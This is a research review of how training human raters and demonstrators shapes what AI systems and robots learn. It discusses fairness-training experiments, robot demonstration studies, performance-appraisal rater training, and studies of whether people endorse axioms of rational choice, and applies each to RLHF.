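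In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. Some participants read that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. They did not learn how the AI would use their choices.

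In the first experiment, 110 people trained the AI and 103 were in a control group. Those who trained it rejected more offers of $3 or less, with no difference on higher offers. The second experiment tested whether people rejected low offers only to get better offers for themselves later. It compared 127 people who expected to face the AI they trained, 107 who expected that only other people would face it, and 101 in a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group and did not differ significantly from each other.

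The reported statistics imply that training the AI changed acceptance of unfair offers by about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. These effects are larger than we might expect from an icon and a sentence. But participants gave up very little money. They received 5 percent of their winnings from one round chosen at random, so rejecting a $3 offer lost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or less than a cent on average. People might be less willing to teach fairness if it lost them more money.

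### Whether the change lasts

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. People again rejected more unfair offers when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers.

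Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but people may instead have decided what they considered a fair offer and seen no reason to change their minds. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that the researchers did not ask them about their motives. In the same article, Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. Whatever the cause, designers can't assume that an instruction stops affecting raters once it is removed. If they test two sets of instructions on the same people, the first set may influence the answers given under the second.

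Later experiments tested whether people train AI by instinct or by strategy. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, and that they or other people would later make offers to it. Participants who expected to make those offers themselves could earn more by accepting low offers during training, both immediately and later, when the AI would have learned to accept low offers from them. Across three experiments, people who trained the AI still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that these participants relied more on intuition than on calculation. But someone who wanted the AI to promote fairness would also reject these offers deliberately, so we can't tell from the choices alone how carefully people thought.

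The effect also depends on whether people take in what they are told. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked some participants for permission to use their choices for AI training and offered them details. Most agreed, but most did not read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, long and short explanations had similar effects.

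RLHF raters usually know that they are training an AI, so developers can't avoid the influence of that knowledge by not mentioning it. They can only decide how much to emphasize it. A paragraph in the instructions about the purpose of the work may affect raters who read carefully more than others. The resulting disagreement would look like a difference in values even if it came only from who had read the instructions.

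It isn't obvious which answers developers should want. If they want to know what a person would accept in everyday life, the person's wish to teach an AI distorts the evidence. A program that treats a rejected offer as an ordinary choice will overestimate how much the person dislikes low offers, much as Milli and Dragan's literal robot misinterprets someone who is trying to teach it. But if developers want to know how people think an AI should behave, a person who is trying to teach it may give the more relevant answer.

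### Choosing a question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose "Which path do you prefer?" because they wanted a question with little influence on the answers. Even so, in the game without chance, 70 percent of the answers matched regret and 55 percent matched partial return. A developer whose program assumes partial return would collect data that fits that assumption poorly with this question, even though it sounds neutral. If people also form some preferences only when asked, even a perfectly neutral question may have no existing preference to uncover.

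Developers therefore have to choose which influence they want. The results for "decision-making" and "start with" suggest that developers can't predict a question's effect just by reading it, so they need to test it on raters first. The test would have to be larger than the experiments so far. If a tenth of the variation again comes from differences between people, a developer would need about 45 people for each wording, each giving 50 answers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 55 to 65 percent.

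A pilot on a game with known rewards can show which preference model a question leads raters to follow and whether the program learns better from their answers. But a wording that works in the game may not work for chatbot answers, where "immediate outcomes" could mean the user's first reaction or whether the advice solves the problem at hand. Developers could run a second pilot on the real material, randomly giving raters different wordings for the same pairs. This would show how much the raters' verdicts depend on the wording, but not which verdicts are more accurate, because the true reward is unknown.

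## Experiments that train people to teach robots

Robots can learn from demonstrations as well as from comparisons. A demonstrator moves the robot's arm, steers it remotely or acts out the task, and the robot learns a policy, a rule that turns what its sensors detect into movements. Researchers can tell more easily whether training has helped demonstrators than whether it has helped raters, because they can watch whether the robot picks up an object.

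### Machine teaching

Much of this research relies on machine teaching, which reverses the usual problem in machine learning. It starts with a known learner and a known target, and looks for the data that would bring the learner closest to the target:

best data = the set of at most N examples that minimises the distance between what the learner learns and the target

For example, suppose a learner draws a straight line through two points, and each point may be up to 0.1 too high or too low. The slope can be wrong by as much as 0.2 if the points are 1 unit apart, but by only 0.02 if they are 10 units apart. A good teacher therefore chooses points that are far apart.

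A program can solve this problem only if it has the exact target, and anyone who has the target could give it to the robot directly. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, use people to get round this. They work out the ideal data for a simple skill and train people to produce data like it. They hope that these people, who resemble Milli and Dragan's pedagogic humans, will then also teach better when nobody can write the target down. For a simple learner, they show that:

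error in the learned skill ≤ c × distance between the person's actions and the ideal actions

Here c depends on the situations in which the person gives an action. The researchers chose those situations, so people only had to learn to give actions closer to the ideal ones.

### Successful demonstrations can teach badly

*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) applies the idea to a robot that uses a neural network to learn from depth-camera data. Nobody can write down the ideal settings for such a network, so the researchers judge a set of demonstrations by how often the robot succeeds after learning from it.

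The researchers began in simulation with two tasks, grasping an object and inserting a peg. A script generated sets of 30 demonstrations, all of which completed the task without a collision. In some sets the path, grip angle and timing all stayed consistent, and in the others one of these varied. They trained four robots on each kind of set and gave each robot ten attempts.

| What varied between demonstrations | Success at grasping | Success at insertion |
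|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Angle of grip | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Varying a single feature lowered the robots' success by 70 percentage points on average. A robot that sees similar scenes followed by different movements has no single movement to copy, and 30 demonstrations give it little chance to work out what explains the difference. The researchers chose 30 because it was the smallest number that reliably worked with this learner, so variation might do less harm in a larger set. Consistency beat the three inconsistent patterns they tested, but some other way of teaching might work better still.

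### Training twenty novices

Sun and colleagues then tried to teach this consistency to people. They randomly assigned 20 people with no knowledge of robotics to two groups of ten. Everyone wore a headset and moved real objects by hand, keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. The trained group practiced grasping and lifting a prism 90 times with augmented reality, in which the headset adds graphics to the wearer's view of the room. It displayed three cues:

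- A tube marked the path. Movement inside it appeared green and movement outside it red.
- Coloured layers marked where to grip the object, and the gripper turned green when its angle was right.
- A bar compared the person's speed with an upper limit.

The control group practiced 90 times without the cues. Before and after this practice, everyone gave sets of 30 demonstrations without cues. The researchers trained a separate robot on each set and gave it ten attempts. The table shows the average success rates.

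| Task | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects into a bowl, in order, after practice | 55% | 0% |

The test statistics imply that the groups did not overlap. On both the prism and the cube, every trained person improved more than anyone in the control group, and on the longer task every trained person's robot did better than any control participant's. These are very large effects for a study of 20 people.

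Practice alone did not teach the control group to demonstrate in a way the robot could learn from, even though their demonstrations completed the task. The researchers checked that every demonstration worked by replaying it on the real arm before training any robot. On the prism, the typical difference in grip angle between two demonstrations by the same person fell from 19 degrees to 4 in the trained group, but stayed at about 21 degrees in the control group.

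Lifting the cube was a fairly easy test of transfer. The trained group had never practiced it with cues, but they had already demonstrated it 30 times, and lifting a cube is much like lifting a prism. The longer task was harder because the robot had to put two new objects into a bowl in the right order, although it could still use the same kind of grasp.

The experiment doesn't show whether people needed the headset lesson, because the control group had no advice. A third group could have read a single sentence asking them to move, grip and time every demonstration in the same way, to test whether that worked as well as the cues. The comparison also leaves out the work of practicing. A designer who wanted the robot to learn only one task could record the 90 practice attempts and train it on 120 demonstrations instead of 30.

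Ten other novices used an existing system that displays warnings during recording, for example when a movement is too fast or beyond the robot's reach. Their robots succeeded 20 percent of the time on the prism, 27 percent on the cube and never on the longer task. General warnings apparently did not produce the consistency this robot needed. But the warnings also differed in content from the cues, so the comparison can't show whether training people beforehand works better than helping them while they record.

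### Two months later

The same 20 people returned about two months later. They had not used the equipment in between, and they received no cues or reminder of the lesson. In one task, the robot had to get past an obstacle on the left or right to grasp an object, and each person gave 30 demonstrations of each route. The trained group's robots succeeded in 48.5 percent of attempts, compared with 24.5 percent for the control group. Everyone then taught the robot to handle five kinds of fruit, and the success rates were 84.6 percent for the trained group and 45.6 percent for the control group.

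This is the strongest evidence so far that people can keep a teaching skill and use it on new tasks. It is less clear how much the trained group forgot. Its lead was 55 to 66 points right after practice, and 24 and 39 points two months later, but the tasks had changed. The fruit, for instance, seems to have been easier to teach, since even the control group's robots did much better with it than with the blocks. The researchers could have measured forgetting directly by repeating the prism task.

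### Teaching people to give rewards

The same researchers had already trained people in something closer to reward learning. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked novices to score a robot arm's movements with a slider. Each screen displayed the arm's position and one movement. When the aim was to reach a certain point, the ideal reward was:

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

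With distances in millimetres, an arm that is 30 mm from the target and moves 20 mm earns −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13, whether it moves towards the target or away from it. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since most people would presumably give a higher score for moving towards the target. Someone who does that is judging the decision, much as a rater who follows the regret model does. But this robot's algorithm already calculates where a movement leads, so it needs only the immediate reward, and scores that also reflected future rewards would distort what it learns.

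The lesson introduced one part of the formula at a time. Participants first learned that positions equally far from the target should get equal rewards, then that direction doesn't affect the reward, and then how distance and the length of the movement lower it. Finally, they practiced on random cases. A blue bar showed the ideal reward next to the one they had chosen. The control group did the same exercises without the blue bar. Each group had ten people.

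For each test, participants scored eight movements, the smallest number from which the algorithm could learn the skill. After the lesson, the trained group's errors on the practiced skill fell by 83 percent, and their robots' movements strayed 89 percent less from the ideal path. The control group did not improve significantly.

The researchers then tested a skill that the lesson had not covered, moving the arm to a line instead of a point. The trained group's scoring errors fell by 64 percent, so the training carried over. Their robots' path errors fell by 70 percent, which the paper's abstract presents as an improvement, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of moving earn the same total reward on this task, which makes path error a poor measure. But the robots' total reward, which should be less affected, did not improve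 significantly either (p = 0.16).

The drop in scoring errors on the practiced skill has a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, which is too small for a test of this kind on ten people. The researchers probably treated the group's 80 scores as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. An 83 percent improvement is still hard to attribute to chance.

The lesson also taught people both what the designers valued and how to express it, two things that are meant to be separate in the case for training raters. The formula penalises long movements because the designers wanted smooth motion that wouldn't damage the robot. In one exercise, a movement that reaches the target gets the lowest score of all, −100, because it is so long. Someone who only wants the arm to reach the target has no reason to give that score. The measured improvement therefore combines both kinds of learning.

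### Earlier evidence on retention and transfer

All of these experiments come from one research group at King's College London, whose earlier results were less consistent. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured teaching efficiency, which is the share of situations the robot can handle divided by the number of demonstrations. In their first experiment, 30 people taught a robot arm to move through a small maze. A display of where the robot would succeed or fail raised median efficiency from 7.6 to 13.4 percent. (The paper calls this an improvement of about 180 percent, but it is a rise of 76 percent.)

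In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a robot to remove plants from a tray. Some watched the robot try five well-spread plants after each demonstration, and their efficiency averaged 23.5 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for people who got no feedback. People who chose which attempts to watch reached only 15.3 percent, so they were apparently not good at testing what the robot had learned. But the group with the highest efficiency also left the most plants that the robot could not pick up. They may have stopped too early, or run out of time while watching the robot. The feedback continued in all three sessions, so the study did not test whether its benefits would last after it stopped.

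Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, tested this kind of training with 32 people and a simulated pendulum. People chose two examples for the robot, and one group saw a score out of 100 for how informative the pair was. The score improved their choices while they could see it. Once it was removed, they kept almost none of the improvement on the skill they had practiced, but they chose significantly better examples for a different skill. This combination is odd, and because the training was a single guided trial, chance may explain some of it.

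Zhu and colleagues gave people more practice and more informative feedback. In two experiments with 32 people each, trained participants completed eight rounds in which they saw an arrow for the ideal action beside their own. In the simulated experiment, their error had fallen 69 percent by the end of the guided rounds. It was still 51 percent below its starting level without the arrows, and 50 percent below on a new skill. The experiment with a physical robot gave similar results, but both experiments tested people straight after practice. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that untrained people kept adjusting the direction of their actions but rarely the size, so they never found the real fault.

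*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that a robot can train its own teacher. In the study, 26 people taught a simulated robot to push a cube round an obstacle. The robot requested demonstrations from half of them in order of difficulty, starting near the goal, and from the rest wherever it was most uncertain. People then gave demonstrations from starting positions they chose themselves. Robots trained on these had a median success rate of 90 percent in the first group and zero in the second. On a new task with an extra obstacle, the medians were 45 percent and zero. But the researchers seem to have trained each group's robots with the algorithm that had made the requests, so a better algorithm, rather than better teaching, could account for much of the gap. The change in success rate from before the requests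 to after them is a fairer measure, and its median was only 15 points in the first group and zero in the second.

### Consistency and diversity

Demonstrations that suit one robot may not suit another. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had 18 novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Some saw the whole hand, and others saw only dots at its fingertips and joints. Novices whose display highlighted the dots on the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for those who saw the whole hand. Of all the novices' demonstrations, this group's produced the worst results for a robot that learned from ordinary depth-camera data (46 percent success) but the best for a robot that received the positions of the same dots (57 percent). So training people to teach one kind of robot might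 need to be replaced when the robot learns from different data.

People who teach the same robot also need to be consistent with one another. One person may reach across a table and then down to pick up a nut, while another reaches down and then across. Both methods work, but a robot that learns from a few examples of each may fail. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues therefore trained newcomers to match the robot's existing behaviour. Newcomers watched examples of it, then gave demonstrations while an indicator turned green for matching actions and red for conflicting ones. The program rejected demonstrations with too many conflicts and showed the worst moments beside a matching example.

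The table shows the robots' average success rates before and after learning from newcomers.

| Task | Before newcomers | With untrained newcomers | With trained newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer into a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

Untrained newcomers made the robot perform worse on every task. In the simulated tasks, removing their conflicting actions afterwards hardly helped, so filtering alone does not explain the trained newcomers' advantage. But the hammer and egg experiments had only four participants each, and all of them worked first without feedback and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

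Gandhi and colleagues point out that their method treats the first demonstrator's habits as correct. If the first person pours cereal before milk, the program will steer later demonstrators towards doing the same, even if they prefer to pour the milk first. They chose tasks where people were unlikely to care about such differences, and hoped that later systems would let people with strong preferences override the default.

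In the obstacle task in the 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, the researchers told everyone to give 30 demonstrations of each of two routes, left and right. The trained group's robots went left in 42.5 percent of attempts and right in 57.5 percent, and they succeeded more often than the control group's robots on both routes. The study shows that people can be consistent within each of two assigned methods, which is useful if designers already know which differences they want to keep. It doesn't show that training preserves diversity, because people who had practiced staying inside a single tube might well have used only one route if they could choose.

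It also avoided conflicts between people, because each robot learned from one person. The consistency measures compared only demonstrations by the same person. Everyone in the trained group had practiced the same path, grip and speed limit, so different people's demonstrations probably also became more alike, but the researchers did not report this.

### Judgments with no success test

RLHF is closer to Gandhi and colleagues' setting, because many raters usually contribute to one reward function. The control groups in the robot studies suggest that practice alone won't make those raters easier to learn from. People also seem to need feedback on what the system has learned, because they have trouble working it out themselves.

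Researchers could judge whether the training had worked by whether the robot lifted the prism or dropped it, and that test doesn't depend on what the lesson taught. No such test exists for whether one chatbot answer is kinder or fairer than another. Developers can measure how often raters agree, or how well a reward model predicts their choices, but a lesson can improve both figures without improving the learned reward. For example, raters taught always to choose the longer answer would agree almost perfectly. The reward model would predict their choices very accurately, and the chatbot would learn to write long answers.

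The 2026 robot study included a similar measure. After training, the robots' error in predicting movements from the demonstrators' prism data fell from 0.26 to 0.07, and their success rate rose. The researchers could have learned from the prediction error alone that the demonstrations had become easier to fit, but not whether the robots could do the task. Developers often have only this kind of measure of fit for judgments of value.

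People rarely care whether a hand moves across and then down, so a lesson that removes this difference loses nothing. In judgments of value, however, developers may need to know that raters differ, for example about whether a chatbot should comfort a user or correct a mistake. A lesson that made these raters agree could look as successful as one that taught people to hold a prism at the same angle.

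## Older research on training judges and teaching rules of choice

Like raters in reward learning, managers who rate their employees have no simple test of whether a judgment is right. Psychologists have tried since at least the 1970s to improve these ratings by training the people who give them. In separate research, mostly in economics and decision theory, researchers teach people rules for choosing and then let them reject the rules.

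### Training raters to avoid suspicious patterns

In early training for job appraisals, called rater-error training, instructors explained two patterns to raters and told them to avoid both. Leniency means giving almost everyone high scores. Halo means giving one person similar scores for every quality, as a manager might do for an employee they like.

Raters can follow this advice without judging any better. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that the training could remove the patterns while making ratings less accurate. Raters had learned to give lower and more varied scores, whether or not the employees deserved them. The lesson also made it easy for them to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

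### How researchers measured accuracy

To measure a rater's accuracy, researchers need to know what scores a worker deserves. They usually get these from acted performances. For *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), actors performed two jobs in videotapes of five to nine minutes, following scripts that set how well they performed each aspect of the job. Experts typically score such recordings, and researchers compare other raters' scores with the experts' average.

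Suppose the experts give Anna 6 out of 7 for both punctuality and helpfulness, and give Ben 5 for both. An untrained rater gives both workers 6 for everything. After rater-error training, the same rater gives Anna 6 and 4, and Ben 3 and 5. The training seems to have worked if we look only at the average score, which has fallen from 6 to 4.5, and at the scores' variation, which has increased, but the average squared difference from the experts' scores has risen from 0.5 to 2.

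The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided this kind of error into four parts, which add up to the total:

| Part | What the rater gets wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall level of the scores | 0.25 | 1 |
| Differential elevation | Which workers are better overall | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which qualities are stronger across all workers | 0 | 0 |
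| Differential accuracy | Which worker is good at what | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 2 |

The trained rater correctly puts Anna one point above Ben overall, which the untrained rater did not do, but is wrong about what each is good at. So a rater can improve in one respect even if their total accuracy falls.

For reward learning, some of these errors matter more than others. A program that learns from comparisons uses only the gap between two options, so it doesn't matter if a rater is too generous to both. Training that mainly corrected the overall level of raters' scores would look successful in an appraisal experiment but would not improve the learned reward.

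### Teaching a shared standard

Psychologists proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to rater-error training. Instead of telling raters which patterns to avoid, it teaches them what good and bad performance look like. A typical lesson has four steps:

1. The instructor defines each quality and describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score.
2. Raters watch a recording of someone at work and score it.
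3. The instructor reveals the target scores and explains which behaviour justifies them.
4. Raters repeat the exercise with other recordings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave very similar lessons in the delivery game. The main difference is that a program could calculate the correct answer in the game, while the target scores here depend on experts.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier studies to compare four kinds of training: rater-error training, frame-of-reference training, training that familiarises raters with the qualities they will judge, and training that teaches them to observe behaviour more carefully. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated this work in *Rater training revisited*, using more than four times as many studies, and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve accuracy.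 This training is meant to give raters a shared picture of good performance, which they will use to organise what they see. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) reports an experiment with 174 people in which trained raters were more accurate on Cronbach's measures.

It is less clear which part of the lesson improves accuracy. When researchers tested the parts separately, repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The content of the lesson made raters agree more with one another but did not improve their accuracy further. In another experiment, with 58 students, however, training improved accuracy by more than repeating the test could explain. If practice and feedback produce most of the improvement, developers may be able to leave out much of the explanation, though practice without feedback had almost no effect in the robot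 experiments.

The training also needs to suit the form that raters fill in. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* describes an experiment in which people scored videotaped workers either on a scale with an example of behaviour at each level or on a list that asked how often the worker did certain things. Training designed for the scale improved accuracy on it the most, while only training designed for the list helped people who used the list. Raters also agreed more when their training matched the form. A lesson on comparing segments might therefore be less effective if the question on the screen suggests a different way of judging, such as "Which path do you prefer?" after a lesson about scores.

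### What expert scores take for granted

Researchers can script an actor to interrupt a customer twice, but someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for an interruption. In frame-of-reference training, the instructor teaches raters the experts' answer, and researchers then use the experts' scores to test whether the raters have improved. Higher accuracy therefore shows that raters have learned the experts' standard, but not that the standard is right.

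Employers may not mind, because they are entitled to decide what counts as good work. The same is true of AI developers who only want raters to apply the developers' judgment. But if raters are supposed to report what they or their community value, a rater who disagrees with the experts has not made a mistake. The disagreement would still lower the rater's accuracy score, and training would appear to correct an error.

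Questions about what happened can avoid this problem, because anyone can check on the recording whether the actor interrupted the customer. Similarly, a developer can check whether a rater noticed a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, but not whether the rater is right that the answer was cold. Woehr and Huffcutt's review treats observational accuracy, or how well raters notice what happened, as a separate outcome from rating accuracy.

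### A rule that its author broke

If no expert can say which judgment is right, researchers can ask the people who made the judgments. Researchers have done this in studies of the axioms of rational choice, which are basic rules that choices should follow. One example is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

The best-known dispute is about the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom. In one example, you will draw one of 100 lottery tickets. You first choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

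| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and then D. The sure-thing principle forbids this combination. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. If u is the value someone places on a prize, in millions of dollars, both choices depend on a single question:

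Is 0.11 × u(1) greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)?

Someone who answers yes should choose A and C, and someone who answers no should choose B and D. The economist Maurice Allais argued that choosing A and D is also reasonable. Option A offers certainty, which is worth giving something up for, but C and D are both risky, so a person might as well choose D for its larger prize.

At a 1952 conference in Paris, Allais presented choices of this kind to Leonard Savage, a statistician whose own theory included the sure-thing principle. Savage's answers violated the principle, but he thought it over, changed his choice and later wrote that he had "corrected an error".

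### Arguments on both sides

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. Participants made a pair of choices like those above. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their minds, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. However, the study had only 29 participants and their choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

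A later experiment repeated the test with 147 people who chose for real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle and 87 followed it. Of the 60, 32 switched to following it after reading the argument in its favour, but 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument. The total number who broke it therefore hardly changed, from 60 to 61. The 32 switches are not enough to conclude that about half of the people who broke the principle at first had made a mistake by their own standards.

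Some of these people might have chosen differently the second time without reading an argument, and no group repeated the choices without one. Even so, the result suggests a risk in teaching raters only the case for a rule. Many may move towards the rule, but the opposite case might have moved almost as many away from it.

### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to judge the rules themselves, before they saw any choice to which the rules applied. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, completed three stages:

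1. They decided which rules they wanted to follow. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and a short text explained each rule. If a participant selected a rule, it could later make a choice for them that determined their pay. If not, they would make that choice themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took many of these from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
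3. They saw each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The researchers tested six standard rules, including transitivity and independence, and the reverse of each, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Nobody has a good reason to want a reversed rule, so anyone who selected one had probably misunderstood it or wanted to please the researchers.

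On average, participants selected the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed rules 11 percent. But people who had selected a standard rule broke it in their own choices 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not selected it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So raters who say they agree with a guideline may not apply it.

The table shows what people did about the conflicts. It includes an online experiment with 500 people that tested only the independence axiom and its reverse.

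| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Six reversed rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471 conflicts) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online (216 conflicts) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

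In the laboratory, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop a standard rule. With the reversed rules, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often see breaking the standard rules as a mistake, but caution against generalising.

The online results are less encouraging. Participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit reversed independence as to fit independence itself. Changing a choice to match a rule is therefore weak evidence of accepting the rule, unless people treat a bad rule differently. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were also more willing to side with the independence axiom. Of these, 36 percent changed their choices and 17 percent dropped the rule, compared with 27 and 30 percent of those with above-average scores. Some participants may have followed the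 rule because they trusted it more than their own reasoning.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. People may have wanted to follow the rule in general but make an exception, or they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing without a rule cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

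### Which rules people accept

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to rules tested with more lotteries. After correcting for this as far as they could, they found that people revised their choices to fit a standard rule more often than its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice should also pick tea when the juice has run out. Bayle and colleagues then tested this rule on 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

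Some of the other four rules had too little data to show a difference. One reversed rule had only seven conflicts and another had eight. The evidence on independence is stronger, because the online experiment had hundreds of conflicts and found no difference. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after an explanation.

The two rules that passed this test matter for reward learning because any program that gives each option a single score assumes that people's underlying preferences follow both, apart from random errors. Independence matters too, because a system that maximises average reward must follow it. If its reward depends only on the prize, such a system can't represent someone who prefers A and D for Allais's reason.

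Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment to give people a fairer chance to reject the rules. They left out the reversed rules, since these might make the standard ones look better by comparison. They also picked lotteries that people might have a reason to choose against the rule. For example, one lottery offered a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9, while another offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9. The first is better according to one of the rules. But a fifth of the time, it paid nothing when the second would have paid €30, and some people might want to avoid that disappointment. (This is regret in the everyday sense. The regret score used in preference models ignores luck.)

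All 237 participants in the main analysis could revise any of their choices, including those that followed the rules. On average, they had selected the four rules 61 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the six rules in the earlier experiment. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person in the end accepted the rule and followed it, and as intentional if the person in the end rejected the rule and still broke it. Of the violations that fit either definition, 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

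This way of counting favours the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck's. People who had not selected a rule, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as breaking it on purpose. They would count as having made a mistake only if they made the effort to change their choices. The lotteries also made breaking the rule unusually tempting. Together, the two experiments suggest that whether people accept a rule depends heavily on the rule, the examples and the effort needed to revise their choices, so a developer can't assume that raters will accept a rule just because it sounds reasonable.

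### Agreement, accuracy and endorsement

An experiment on training raters can measure three outcomes. Agreement is how often raters give the same answers as one another. Accuracy is how closely their answers match a standard someone else set. Endorsement is whether raters still accept a rule after seeing where it conflicts with their own judgment.

Suppose a company teaches its raters that a correct chatbot answer is always better than a kind one. If the raters then agree with each other more often, that may only be because they have learned the same rule. If their ratings also match those of the company's experts, they have learned it well. But neither kind of agreement can show whether raters think the rule is right, because a rater who is convinced by it and one who follows it only to keep the job will give the same ratings.

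The company can tell these two raters apart by letting them freely revise their earlier judgments. It could show each rater a pair of answers they judged before the lesson, along with which one the rule would choose. The rater could then change their judgment, reject the rule for that pair or leave the conflict unresolved, with no effect on their pay or their prospects of more work. This would give the rater who was only following instructions a chance to reject the rule. Participants in the delivery game never had this chance, although they rated how often they agreed with the rule.

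The experiments on axioms suggest how to make such a test more reliable. Some raters should see a reversed rule, such as "the kinder answer is always better", to show how many would accept any rule they were given. The company should also present reasons for and against the rule, and make every response take the same effort, so that tired raters picking the easiest one aren't mistaken for raters who have made a decision.

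A company that sets the standard and only wants raters to apply it may not need them to agree with it. If the company wants to learn what raters value, the pairs on which they reject the rule are probably the most useful part of the test. For example, if raters accept that correctness comes first for questions about tax but not for questions about a dying parent, the rule leaves out something they care about.

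## Studies of disagreement and what agreement can hide

Suppose raters compare two answers to a user who has shared a weak poem. Answer A lists the poem's faults, and answer B encourages the user to keep writing. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the logistic formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Now suppose raters receive new guidelines to put honesty before encouragement, and 95 percent choose A. The gap rises to ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, but the raters' values may not have changed. Some may be choosing A only to follow the guidelines, even though they would rather receive B themselves.

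### What the trained system loses

The new reward function gives A the same lead it would have if nearly everyone had preferred A without being told to. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a system trained on raters' pooled choices affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. The proof assumes that people judge answers by adding up weighted features, and that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. In the poem example, the system would give answer A 60 percent of the time before the new guidelines and 95 percent after.

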